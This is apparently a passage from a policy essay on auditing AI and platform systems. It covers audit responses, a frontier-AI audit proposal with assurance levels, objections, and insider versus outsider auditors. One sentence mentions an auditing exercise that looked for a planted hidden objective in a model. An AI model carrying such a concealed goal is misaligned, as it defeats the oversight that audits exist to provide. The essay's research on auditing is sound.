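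**Responding to findings.** The Act lets a platform reject its auditor's recommendations if it gives reasons, as X did. A voluntary audit may have even less effect. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* recounts that in 2020, auditors commissioned by Facebook sharply criticised its record on civil rights. The company promised to adopt more, but not all, of their proposals, and nobody could enforce that promise. A stronger law would set a deadline for responding and let a regulator judge the company's reasons. It should not force companies to accept every recommendation, since auditors can be wrong.

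### A plan for frontier AI companies

The January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues combines several of these measures for companies that build the most advanced AI models. Auditors would examine the risks of deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction or encouragement of self-harm. They would look at the whole company, including models it uses only internally and how its managers make safety decisions.

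The four levels of assurance indicate how far an audit's result can be trusted. At the first level, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can mainly comment on a particular system. At the second, they see more non-public information, take less on trust and assess the company more broadly. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for every company in the group and want the leading companies to reach the second soon. At the top two levels, auditors would take still less on trust. These levels are not yet feasible, and Brundage and colleagues call for research and early trials to make them so.

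Auditors would also state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion would lapse when those conditions changed. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a new review, and automated checks would monitor for smaller changes between reviews. This would address a problem that yearly reports can't, since a company may change its system the day after the auditor leaves.

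To discourage companies from looking for a lenient auditor, the proposal includes standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. It also suggests that governments require audits when they buy AI, which would give companies a commercial reason to agree to be audited.

This plan could produce evidence that outsiders can't get. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could check, for example, its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal intent. But the case for the plan relies mostly on comparisons with financial auditing and product testing, and some of its contributors work for organisations that assess AI models and might benefit from the plan. The public might see only a summary or a redacted report, while the full version went to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, a regulator.

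### Objections and replies

Critics worry that an audit can make a weak system look credible. The German Marshall Fund cites a privacy assessment that Google submitted to US regulators. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, even though courts had ruled against Google several times in the same period. Such assessments measure a company against its own goals, which makes them easier to pass.

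Compulsory audits often do report failures. In 2025, 19 of the 23 platforms and search engines received a negative overall opinion, so auditors do not simply approve everything. But a reader learns little from an overall opinion when most platforms receive the same one. Opinions on individual duties are more useful, provided the auditor explains what they tested and what they left out.

Another objection is that fixed checklists limit what auditors look for. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) observes that laws and prominent audits concentrate on named uses, such as hiring, and on set measures of disparity, while too little attention goes to discovering new harms. An auditor who calculated only New York's impact ratios would not discover that the hospital group's filter misreads two-column CVs.

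*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, whose authors carry out audits under the New York law, argues for fixed public criteria because they show readers what an auditor checked. The company can run the tests itself, and the auditor verifies their quality. This is efficient and separates the people who test from those who judge the tests, but it leaves the company to do most of the searching for problems. A reasonable compromise is to require a fixed set of measures, so that results are comparable, and to set aside part of every audit for problems that users or outside researchers have raised.

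Accreditation could shut out independent critics. If only accredited auditors had legal protection, a journalist or a group of users would face more risk than a consultancy the company had hired. Users noticed Twitter's cropping without any qualifications as auditors. Brundage and colleagues want several levels of certification, which might help smaller organisations. An even safer approach would require accreditation only for access to confidential material and for official certificates, and would protect everyone else according to how carefully they test.

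Rights of access tend to favour large institutions. Raji and colleagues criticised the Digital Services Act for giving outside access only to academic researchers, and even a university team that included a legal scholar failed when it applied for access under Article 40. The need to protect private data and check who receives them justifies strict security rules, but it doesn't justify leaving each applicant to pay for its own lawyers and secure computers. A public body could provide both to small teams.

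### A few auditors inside or many outside

Governments and funders with a limited budget may have to choose between a few embedded auditors with deep access and many independent ones with little. Suppose a fault is visible in a system's outputs, and one embedded auditor has a 60 per cent chance of finding it, while each of 100 outsiders has a 2 per cent chance. If the outsiders work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. If they all use the same method and look in the same places, that chance could be close to 2 per cent. So the outsiders are worth having mainly if they differ in background and approach.

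Outsiders could not have found the bias in the health-risk score without the hospital's records, however many of them had tried. A hundred outsiders running separate tests will also raise more false alarms, which only someone with better data can resolve. But a company can more easily influence two or three auditors who depend on it for access, as METR's researchers acknowledged after their investigation at OpenAI.

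No study has compared embedded auditors with outsiders on the same deployed products. In the exercise where auditors looked for a planted objective, those with deep access did better, but ChatGPT's users noticed a fault that OpenAI's own tests had missed. Since outsiders are better at finding unexpected problems and insiders at measuring them, a sensible law would combine their work. It could require embedded auditors to investigate the most plausible outside reports, use the company's records to estimate how common each failure is, and publish the estimates.

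If embedded auditors looked only at what outsiders reported, they would mostly investigate conspicuous failures. Raji and colleagues found that because regulators in other fields lack staff, a complaint or a rough estimate of risk is more likely to trigger an inspection than a rule that covers everyone. Embedded auditors should therefore also draw some cases at random from the company's records, including from parts of the system that nobody has complained about.
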